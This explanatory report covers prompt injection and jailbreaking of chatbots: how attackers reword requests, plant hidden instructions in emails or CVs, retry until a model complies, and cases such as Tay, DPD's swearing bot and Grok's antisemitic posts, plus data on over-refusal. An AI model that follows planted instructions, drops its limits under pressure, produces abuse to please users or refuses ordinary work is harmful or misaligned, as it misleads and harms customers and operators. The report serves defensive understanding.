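# Prompt manipulation of generative AI: offensive, misleading and phishing output, and its effect on trust

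## What is prompt manipulation, and who does it to whom?

Prompt manipulation means wording or placing text so that a generative AI model produces output its operator did not want. The operator is the company or institution that deploys the model to its customers, patients or staff, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website or a hospital with a tool that drafts discharge letters. The unwanted output may be an insult, a false claim about a medicine or a fraudulent email. The people who do this include criminals, bored customers, political campaigners and security researchers looking for weaknesses before someone else finds them.

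The term "prompt injection", which describes one family of these techniques, dates from 2022, and no one has yet found a complete defence against it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in its briefing *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

### What a model receives

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its maker trains it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text so far. It writes an answer by predicting one token after another. Related models turn written instructions into images, audio or video. The text given to any of these models is the prompt, and in a commercial product the user writes only part of it.

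The rest comes from the system prompt and retrieved documents. The system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer or company gives the model before any user writes to it. Users normally cannot see it. Retrieved documents are web pages, emails, files or database records that the software around the model fetches and adds to the prompt, so the answer can draw on material outside the model's training data.

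In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a financial assistant whose system prompt tells the model to be helpful and concise. A user asks for a company's net income in the first quarter of 2020, and the model answers $2.5 billion. When the user then asks about operating cash flow, the software gives the model the system prompt, the earlier question and answer, the new question, and the company's results announcements.

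The model thus receives text from the developer, the user and strangers as one continuous run. NIST traces many of these applications' security weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that instructs a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that line as an instruction, even though the employer meant the whole CV to be treated as data.

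Where the output goes also matters. Some output only appears on a screen. But an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, can send a message or change a record before anyone has looked at the output.

### Three stages of protection

Companies usually guard such a system at three points. First, a filter checks the request before it reaches the model. This filter is a classifier, a program (often itself a language model) that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. Second, the model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests. After the initial training on raw text, people write examples of good answers and rank alternative answers, and the maker adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer, which include such refusals. Third, another filter checks the finished answer and can withhold it.

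*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes this sequence and reports tests of two filters on one of Meta's downloadable Llama models. The filters gave better protection than the model's training alone, but an automated attack, in which one model rewords a request until another complies, still succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI's filter, applied to both requests and answers, also led to many more refusals of harmless requests. These results are for models and filters from mid-2025.

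A false notice from a bank may be hard to detect at any stage, because the harm lies in the user's purpose, which need not appear in the text. If the request mentions fraud, the first filter can stop it. But if the user asks for a courteous letter about a frozen account, the bank's own staff might have written both the request and the letter, so neither filter has anything suspicious to detect, and the model's training gives it little reason to refuse.

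Some filters do not cover offensive, misleading or phishing output. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safeguards that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, listed in its safety framework: training to decline harmful requests, a system prompt with the basic refusal policy, and filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. On that description, only the training and the system prompt would apply to a request for an insult or a forged bank notice.

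Hospitals may want more than three stages. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose first checking the user's identity and number of requests. As the last stage, a person must approve any high-impact action, such as a change to a clinical record, before the system carries it out.

### Four positions for an attacker

Suppose customers receive a false notice that their bank has frozen their accounts and that they must confirm their details to release them. Such a notice can come about in four ways, depending on the attacker's position, and the victim is not always the same.

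A fraudster can ask a general-purpose chatbot to write a phishing email that impersonates a bank, reword the request until the model complies, and send the result to ten thousand people. This harms anyone who hands over a password and, to a lesser degree, the bank. The victims need never have used a chatbot, and even those who recognise the fraud usually cannot tell that a model wrote the email. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 online safety specialists, whose fields included scams, harassment and elections. The specialists expected generative AI to help both sides, with attackers pulling ahead at first because the technology makes harmful content faster to produce and demands less skill. Manipulation is sometimes unnecessary. Kelley and colleagues point out that people can run open-source models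 with fewer built-in restrictions, and a fraudster using one of those has fewer restrictions to get around.

A prankster or a critic of a bank can lead the bank's own chatbot into announcing that the bank has frozen everyone's accounts, then post a screenshot. The user knows how the answer came about, but the screenshot embarrasses the bank and frightens any customer who believes it. People who see the screenshot often don't see the earlier messages, so they can't tell whether the chatbot made the claim unprompted or the user worked to get it. The bank can tell if it keeps records of the chatbot's conversations.

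A dishonest developer builds an app that poses as a banking helper and writes a system prompt telling the model to convince each visitor of the freeze and collect the details. Visitors ask honest questions and receive a tailored false notice. They bear the loss, and because they cannot see the system prompt, they have no direct way to discover the cause. The operator is the attacker here, so the parties who did not want the output are the visitors and the company that made the model. Security definitions tend to omit this case because they treat the developer as the party to protect. NIST, for instance, classes the application designer's instructions as "higher-trust" than the user's. GAO's account is broader and includes cybercriminals who modify a system for malicious use.

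A third party can bring about the same result without opening the assistant. For example, an attacker hides text in an email, and a customer asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The model treats the hidden text as an instruction and adds a false notice to the summary, saying that the bank has frozen the customer's account and giving a number to call. The customer loses money, and the company that runs the assistant may lose the customer. Neither knows about the hidden text. The notice comes from a tool the customer chose rather than from a stranger, as an ordinary fraudulent email would. NIST warns that attacks that turn a system to an attacker's purposes can "weaponize the trust" of its users.

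These attackers need different kinds of access. In NIST's terms, the fraudster and the prankster have query access, meaning they can send messages to the model, while whoever planted the text has resource control, meaning they can alter something the model will read. Any public chatbot gives its users query access. Getting resource control can be as simple as emailing someone whose assistant will open the message. NIST also distinguishes the attackers' goals. The fraudster wants "misuse enablement", a way around the restrictions that the system's owner has set. The planted text causes an "integrity violation", in which the system serves the attacker's purpose instead of its intended one.

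### Where jailbreaking ends and injection begins

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get a model to break its own safety rules. Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions although its operator meant it as data or as an ordinary user message. It is usually called indirect prompt injection when a third party plants the text in a web page, email, file or calendar entry. The fraudster who rewords a request is jailbreaking, and the hidden text in the email is an indirect injection. The prankster may be doing either or both, because overriding the bank's system prompt is injection, and getting the chatbot to produce racial abuse would also mean breaking the model's own rules.

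Official and academic sources disagree on how to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. NIST classes jailbreaking and direct prompt injection as direct prompting attacks, which are attacks by the system's main user. A jailbreak targets the restrictions on output, while in direct prompt injection the user adds instructions to those of the application designer. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 list, as Pozo Ramos notes in *jailbreak*, a glossary entry for programmers. Goh and colleagues call jailbreaking "related but distinct".

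UK government guidance updated in March 2026, *AI Insights*, describes jailbreaking as an attempt to access the model's internal workings and prompt injection as an attempt to steer its output. This distinction is hard to apply because a jailbroken chatbot typically shows its user forbidden output without revealing its internal workings. Pozo Ramos offers a more usable test based on what the attack targets. A jailbreak targets the model's own restrictions, while an injection exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in the prompt. Some attacks still fit both terms, since text planted in a web page can contain a jailbreak.

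The choice of definition changes what a ranking or a success rate means. Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP's 2025 definition of the term covers both users who persuade a chatbot to break its rules and strangers who plant text in an email. Practitioners put prompt injection first, for the third year running, because of the danger they see in it, not because such attacks are the most frequent. OWASP (2026) describes the new edition as grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve prompt injection.

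### Disinformation, phishing and trust

Disinformation is false content that someone makes or spreads in order to mislead, while misinformation is spread without that intent. Phishing means sending messages while posing as a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or personal data. The bank notice is phishing in the fraudster's email. It is disinformation in the prankster's screenshot if the prankster means people to believe it, and it becomes misinformation when a worried customer forwards it to relatives.

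Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or organisation when they could lose something if it lets them down. Here, customers can place trust in at least two things, the chatbot and the bank, and may lose trust in one but not the other. Less trust is sometimes better. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, so someone who stops believing an unreliable chatbot has become better calibrated.

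Goh and colleagues warn that a security breach may erode patients' trust in the health care system, and *AI Insights* cites the erosion of public trust in government AI services as a reason to protect them. Neither warning rests on a measured effect. The size of any effect should depend partly on what people find out. A customer who never learns that planted text produced the assistant's summary may blame the bank, the assistant or nobody.

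### Manipulated output and ordinary error

Models also produce false and offensive output when nobody has manipulated them. For example, when a customer asks a bank's chatbot why a card payment failed, the model might invent a freeze on the account. Such inventions are commonly called hallucinations. GAO also recognizes another kind of unprovoked harm, such as when a system fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2026 list has separate entries for misinformation and prompt injection.

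An ordinary error and a manipulated answer may look identical on the screen, but they have different causes and need different remedies. An operator can look for errors by asking the system ordinary questions and checking the answers. This test can miss a weakness to manipulation entirely, because the bad answer appears only when someone deliberately tries to get it.

Some cases fall between the two. Models trained on human approval sometimes give answers that please the user, so a user with a mistaken belief can unintentionally elicit a false answer. Tampering can also happen long before anyone writes a prompt, through data poisoning, which is an attack on the training material. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training tokens, yet the resulting model was more likely to generate medically harmful text.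 If a doctor later asks such a model an innocent question and gets a harmful answer, nobody in the conversation has manipulated the model.

Much of the evidence on trust comes from studies of ordinary error, which measure whether people keep relying on a chatbot after it gets something wrong. How far these results apply to manipulated output probably depends on whether the person knows about the manipulation. If a customer reads a false notice in an assistant's summary and doesn't know that a stranger planted it, there is little reason to expect them to react differently than they would to a hallucinated notice. A customer who learns that a prankster provoked a bank's chatbot can blame the prankster and may forgive the bank, or may decide that a bank whose chatbot is so easily manipulated should not be running one.

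## Why does a change of wording change what a model will do?

A language model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other response, by continuing the text it has received, so changing that text can turn a refusal into an answer. The model itself has no separate rule for when to refuse, though filters may still catch the request or the result.

### One stream of text

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a website looks up a customer by name, a careless programmer may insert the typed text directly into the database command, which lets an attacker type a command instead of a name. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used for database commands. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate from the command so that the database never runs it as an instruction. David C argues that this method does not work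 for language models, because nothing in next-token prediction separates commands from data.

Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. Callers could control the exchange by whistling the right tones, because control signals travelled on the same channel as speech. A new signalling standard ended this in the 1980s by giving control signals their own channel, as Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*.

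Developers of language models try to imitate a separation between instructions and data. They label the parts of a prompt that are data, train models to prioritize the developer's instructions, and run detectors that look for injected commands. David C objects that these measures impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one, so they make a successful injection less likely but don't rule it out. Only the wording of a passage, its position and any labels around it mark it as an instruction, and an attacker controls at least the wording. Blocking known phrases achieves little because there are endless ways to rephrase them. The wording of a prompt can also carry a hostile tone into the answer.

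### Helpfulness against refusal

Separate channels would not stop jailbreaking, because a user's request is supposed to be an instruction. The difficulty comes from training, which rewards a model both for doing what users ask and for declining to do harm. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) calls these "competing objectives". An attacker typically adds a purpose, such as research or education, that strengthens the model's tendency to help relative to its tendency to refuse. Goh and colleagues describe a medical version, in which a user presents a request for unsafe advice as fiction or teaching.

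A stated purpose works partly because it is often true. A bank that trains its staff to spot fraud needs sample phishing messages, and the employee who asks for them may write exactly what a fraudster would write. The model usually cannot check which of them is asking. A model trained to disregard stated purposes will refuse the bank, and one trained to accept them will help the fraudster. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) therefore treats the problem as one of resolving ambiguity as well as deciding whether to refuse.

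Another possible explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to want. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues exploited this tendency over several turns of conversation to extract hidden system prompts, rather than abusive or fraudulent output. Their average success rate across ten models rose from 17.7% to 86.2%. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports a more direct test that trained several models to be less sycophantic and measured how often they refused harmful requests. In a 35-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell by 62% compared with ordinary training, but refusals rose by only 2.1%. In a 2-billion-parameter model, refusals fell. Attackers may well exploit sycophancy, but on this evidence reducing it does little to stop models from complying with harmful requests.

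### Wording against substance

Safety training uses far fewer examples than the training that gives a model its general abilities. A model can therefore understand and answer requests in forms that its refusal examples never covered, a failure that *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* calls "mismatched generalization". Filters can fail in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if it can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

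In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same dangerous technical information. The model fully answered the request written in neutral engineering language but refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious. The researchers blame training that concentrates on when to refuse and neglects what makes an output unsafe.

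Reliance on wording also causes the opposite error, over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it contains alarming words. Researchers who built XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, attributed this to "lexical overfitting", or sensitivity to particular words instead of meaning, according to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that, throughout safety training, one model processed harmless but toxic-sounding prompts much like truly toxic ones, so learning to refuse the toxic prompts also made it more likely to refuse the harmless ones. For a time, it had about a 10% probability of refusing even normal prompts.

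For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what the training rewards. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and another for compliance with the safety policy, *s*. The reward is their product, *h* × *s*. With invented numbers, a very helpful answer that plainly breaks the policy gets 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a refusal that offers a safe alternative might get 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The model does best by giving as much help as the policy allows, however the user phrased the request. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same for openly malicious ones. It probably helps less against a false bank notice, because the harm depends on who sends the notice and not on its content.

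### The same request, a different answer

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are picked. At zero, the software picks the most probable token each time, though *The Great Pretender* (2026) found that some models vary slightly even then. If an answer could open with either an apology or the first line of the requested email, the draw may determine which one the user gets. In Reuters' 2025 chatbot tests, a bot could refuse a request and then grant it minutes later in a new session.

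Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, repeating each request twenty times per model at different temperatures and with different random starting points. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one type of response (refusal, partial help or full compliance). If partial help counts as refusal, the average drops from about 25% to 11%, and some of the remaining variation came from the AI model that graded the answers. Larsen also found that models responded slightly more consistently to requests containing openly harmful words, which fits the idea that particular words trigger refusal.

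For requests that a model granted at least once, the median expected number of tries was two. This excludes the many requests that the models never granted. Larsen tested no model with more than 12 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for large commercial models.

### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose each try has a chance *p* of success. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

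1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With forty-five tries, it is about 90%.

This arithmetic can make an attack look more effective than it is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published claim that one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival on 31%. The first figure came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

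They also gave Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, 160 supposedly harmful requests, repeating each one fifty times without changing a word. At a high temperature, the model complied at least once with 83% of them. Earlier researchers had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods, though they used a different grader. Many of the requests were not really harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so the 83% mainly shows how much repetition can inflate a score.

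In practice, *p* varies between requests, and tries are not independent. Suppose a model grants half of a set of requests one time in ten and never grants the other half. The average *p* is still 0.05, but only about 44% of the requests have succeeded after twenty tries, and no number of tries can raise that above 50%. Each refusal is evidence that the request belongs to the half that the model never grants. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets *p* vary between requests when it projects the risk of many attempts from a few.

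Attempts within one conversation also affect each other, because earlier messages and refusals remain in the text the model uses to predict its next answer. In 2026, the networking company Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations. The success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% over several turns, while the rate for three Amazon models fell. People also learn from refusals, and a reworded request may have a better chance than the original.

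Companies can lower the chance that a reworded prompt works. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had trained GPT-6 Astra so that the model could refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. The company also retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, so a method that worked last month may no longer work.

### The pressure against refusing

A company could lower *p* by making its model refuse more, but it might lose customers. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting traffic. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, said that companies have to balance too much enforcement against too little to keep their products competitive. He called the resulting defences against fraud "deeply imperfect", since they reject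 some legitimate requests and answer some illegitimate ones. These are two insiders' accounts of a motive, and neither man quantified its effect.

Refusals have visible drawbacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one independent test of long assignments, after flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Another tester published a set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic admitting that keeping its newly visible safeguards robust to jailbreaks would mean more false alarms while it improved its classifiers.

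Better training can ease this trade-off by reducing both harmful answers and over-refusals, though a new version can lose some of the gain. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 still gave harmless responses to most single harmful requests and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Its later Mythos 5.1 also rarely over-refused, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

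### Can anyone always get past the safeguards?

Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, told Reuters in 2025, "You can always bypass these things." He might have meant that some attempt will eventually succeed against any model, or that ordinary users can succeed with little effort.

The evidence so far favours the weaker claim, that some attempt will succeed. By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. Models have since improved. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But a failed search does not prove that none exists. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*,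 the US government had already restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a single cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with it. Anthropic described breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

How hard it is to break a model's protections depends on the model and the subject. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker with little skill could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, but would probably have to spend more than $14,000 on either of the two strongest models. AISI found almost no correlation between general capability and resistance to attack, and attributes the differences mostly to how much effort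 companies put into their defences.

Much of that effort has focused on weapons and hacking. FAR.AI's tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, so its prices provide little direct evidence about insults, false claims or phishing. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives AISI's times as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. It suggests that a category with few innocent uses is easier to defend, and bank letters and political slogans have many. Heiding's remark was therefore close to the truth for everyday fraud and abuse in 2025, even on the stronger reading, and the 2026 price estimates do not overturn it.

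Expert testing and best-of-many success rates show whether any attempt can succeed, because one confirmed success is enough. To learn whether ordinary users can succeed without spending much time or money, a tester needs single-try success rates or the amounts an unskilled person would spend. AISI's times are for experts, and it expects a novice to take far longer.

Companies also publish figures that can't be used to answer either question. OpenAI built its main tests for GPT-5.6 around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often disallowed content appears in ordinary use. Because most users never try to get such content, that rate can be tiny even if a determined user succeeds within minutes.

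Grader errors can also make any of these rates wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time. A grader that is 80% accurate on each system gives one a failure rate of 46% and the other 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers.

An operator may have to worry about manipulation even when any one user is unlikely to succeed. If pranksters make 10,000 independent attempts to get a damaging screenshot from a bank's public chatbot, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

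## How do chatbots come to produce insults, hate speech and abusive images?

A chatbot usually produces abuse because a user has asked for it, or because the conversation so far is so hostile that a hostile reply is the most likely continuation. The operator can make abuse more likely in both cases, sometimes by accident, by changing the system prompt or the software around the model. A stranger can also trigger offensive speech, for instance through a calendar entry that an assistant reads, but in the best-known cases the chatbot's own users provoked it.

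### Tay, 2016

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay answered users in public, and the company expected it to improve through contact with them. Microsoft already had a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which about 40 million people used. The company had given Tay filters and tested it with varied groups of users. Tay gave only safe, canned answers on some sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police.

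Within hours of launch, some users were getting Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and sexist tweets. Often they had Tay repeat what they typed, so their own words appeared under Microsoft's name. Tay generated other offensive tweets itself. When one user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Microsoft began deleting tweets and took Tay offline about 16 hours after the launch, by which time the chatbot had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

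Microsoft apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blaming a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It admitted a "critical oversight" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack, but it did not explain what the vulnerability was. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay tweeted about drugs, got stuck repeating one message several times a second, and went offline again. Microsoft released a successor, Zo, that December.

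Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for the kinds of abuse the company could foresee, but users found another kind within a day. Tay was not a large language model like today's, so the case is weak evidence about current systems.

### DPD's delivery chatbot, 2024

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD, was trying to find a parcel. The company's chatbot could neither help him nor put him through to a member of staff, so he began to play with it. He asked for a joke and then for a poem about a useless delivery chatbot. He got it to swear by telling it to ignore its rules. When he told it to exaggerate its hatred of the company, it called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world", as the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports.

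Although that headline makes the swearing sound like an attack on a customer, the reply that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) quotes in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* contains a swear word in a cheerful promise to be as helpful as possible. The system prioritized pleasing Beauchamp over its instructions to stay polite, and gave him what he had asked for. The harm fell on DPD. One of Beauchamp's posts drew 800,000 views in 24 hours and later reached 1.9 million, according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. Google had previously profiled the chatbot for resolving 32% of customer queries without human help.

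DPD said that it had used AI in its chat successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. It disabled the AI part at once, and the chatbot seemed to be back online by the following Monday. The company's statement did not mention Beauchamp's requests or describe what the update had changed. The update may well have loosened the chatbot's limits, but without those details nobody outside DPD can tell whether the same requests would have failed a day earlier. A month before, a car dealership had a similar problem when its chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar.

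### Grok on X, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When users of X, Musk's social network, tag Grok in a post, it replies in the same public thread. They tagged it in more than 7.1 million posts in the last week of August 2025.

Musk had accused Grok of parroting established media, and on 4 July 2025 he announced that xAI had improved the chatbot significantly. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's system prompt over the same holiday weekend. The new prompt told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

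On 8 July, after a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists", Grok posted replies that linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which twentieth-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. Asked why he would be effective, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. Grok also adopted the name "MechaHitler" and, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025), produced violent depictions of sexual assault. The user who asked about historical figures was plainly inviting an offensive answer but did not dictate it, unlike the people who had Tay repeat their own words.

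xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon. It announced that it was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it. Musk gave his first explanation the next day: "Grok was too compliant to user prompts." It had been, he added, too eager to please and be manipulated.

xAI published a fuller account late on Friday, 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes as a rare apology. The company traced the posts to an update that had introduced "deprecated code", meaning code it no longer meant to use. This code added old instructions to the ones Grok was already receiving, and was active for 16 hours from about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July.

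To find out which instructions were responsible, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and check whether its behaviour changes. The blogger and programmer Willison (2025) reproduces the passage in which xAI identifies three instructions. Grok was not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, "including any hate speech", when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

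Musk's explanation and xAI's are compatible, because users supplied the hostile threads and the company's own instructions told Grok to match them. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that Musk later blamed a "system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok, which comes close to combining the two explanations. But when Musk called Grok "too compliant", he blamed users and a trait of the model, whereas xAI, in its statement of 11 July, blamed a change that it had made. That statement is the better guide to what changed overnight on 7 July, because it is more specific and xAI says that it tested the explanation.

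The faulty update probably does not explain everything. Axios quotes a reply from 5 July, two days before the update, in which Grok repeated an antisemitic trope about Jewish control of Hollywood. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that Grok had already used the antisemitic catchphrase from the 8 July posts hundreds of times. He blamed the instructions from a few days earlier for turning it into "an antisemitism machine". xAI had called the fault independent of the underlying language model, but on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Grok's training data included posts from X. Most likely, the update greatly strengthened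 a tendency that Grok already had.

A change by the operator can make a chatbot produce offensive output without any provocation from users. In May 2025, Grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Its operator, xAI, said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, and promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. Two months later, deprecated instructions went live anyway through a different part of the software.

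After the July incident, xAI deleted those instructions, replayed the threads that had triggered the posts, and added monitoring and checks before release. Even so, when users asked the next model, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" story and gave that name as its answer, according to an xAI post quoted by Willison. Later in 2025, Grok produced what Musk called "absurdly positive" statements about him, and The Daily Dot reports that he again blamed manipulation by users, this time calling it "adversarial prompting".

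### Five parking disputes

Grok's instructions to reflect a post's tone and reply like a human called for behaviour close to what two linguists at Lancaster University were studying at about the same time. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) asked whether a model returns hostility the way people do. They had earlier proposed a principle of reciprocity, which holds that people feel pressure to match the politeness or rudeness they receive.

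The researchers used transcripts of five real arguments over parking spaces, which someone had filmed and put on YouTube. They went through the transcripts turn by turn with ChatGPT 4.0, in a version from 2025. At each step, they gave the model the conversation so far and asked for the most plausible reply by a particular participant. They then asked it to explain its choice. This gave them two versions of each dispute, one with the real replies and one with the model's.

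They scored the rudeness of every turn with a formula:

impoliteness = 2 × (insulting constructions) + (rude words) + (1 if aimed at "you") + (scaled length)

An insulting construction is a conventional pattern such as a threat or name-calling. "Idiot" on its own scores 3, because it is both a construction and a rude word. Adding a swear word raises the score to 4, and putting "you" in front raises it to 5. The length term is the number of standard deviations a turn's word count is above or below the average. Several coders scored the same fifth of the data, and their agreement was substantial to excellent.

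The formula leaves out sarcasm, innuendo and other rudeness that a listener has to infer. The researchers call this implicational impoliteness and coded it separately.

They then drew each dispute as a network, with a dot for each turn and an arrow linking each reply to the turn it answers. Larger dots mark ruder turns, thick arrows mark replies ruder than what provoked them, and dashed arrows mark implied rudeness. The model's turns were less rude than the human ones, but many more of its replies implied rudeness.

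The size of these differences was estimated with Bayesian regression, which combines prior assumptions with the data to give a range of plausible values for each effect. The prior assumptions for the model's data were neutral. The 95% credible interval should contain the true value with 95% probability.

| Estimate | Value | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| How much ruder human turns were than the model's | 0.53 points | 0.08 to 0.97 |
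| Extra rude words in each human turn | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.40 |
| Difference between people and model in reciprocity | 0.10 | −0.44 to 0.65 |
| Rise in the model's rudeness with each turn | 0.08 points | 0.01 to 0.14 |

People were ruder than the model overall, mostly because they swore more. Tantucci and Culpeper found no clear difference between people and the model in how closely replies matched the rudeness of the preceding turns, and they conclude that the model returned rudeness much as people do. But the interval for that difference is wide, so the model may have matched rudeness more or less closely than people did.

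The model's replies became ruder as the disputes went on, by 0.08 points a turn. Over 15 turns that is a little more than one point, about the value of a single rude word, with an interval from a barely noticeable 0.15 points to about two. Late in the disputes, the model produced openly abusive lines, including a threat to scratch someone's car with a key.

More often the model implied its rudeness, which it did in about 27% of its turns, compared with 9% of the human ones. In one dispute, a driver threatened to smash another man's glasses into his face. The man answered with obscenities, while the model wrote, "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" In both sets of data, implied rudeness tended to draw a less rude reply, so sarcasm may have cooled the argument. Yet the main score doesn't count sarcasm, and Culpeper's earlier work suggests that people can find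 unconventional rudeness more offensive than the ordinary kind. The gap of 0.53 points may therefore make the model look milder than a listener would have found it.

In at least one exchange, the model's wording was ruder than that of the person it was standing in for. A woman had joined a quarrel by saying "Excuse me" and asking a driver to move, but in the model's version she told him to get a grip.

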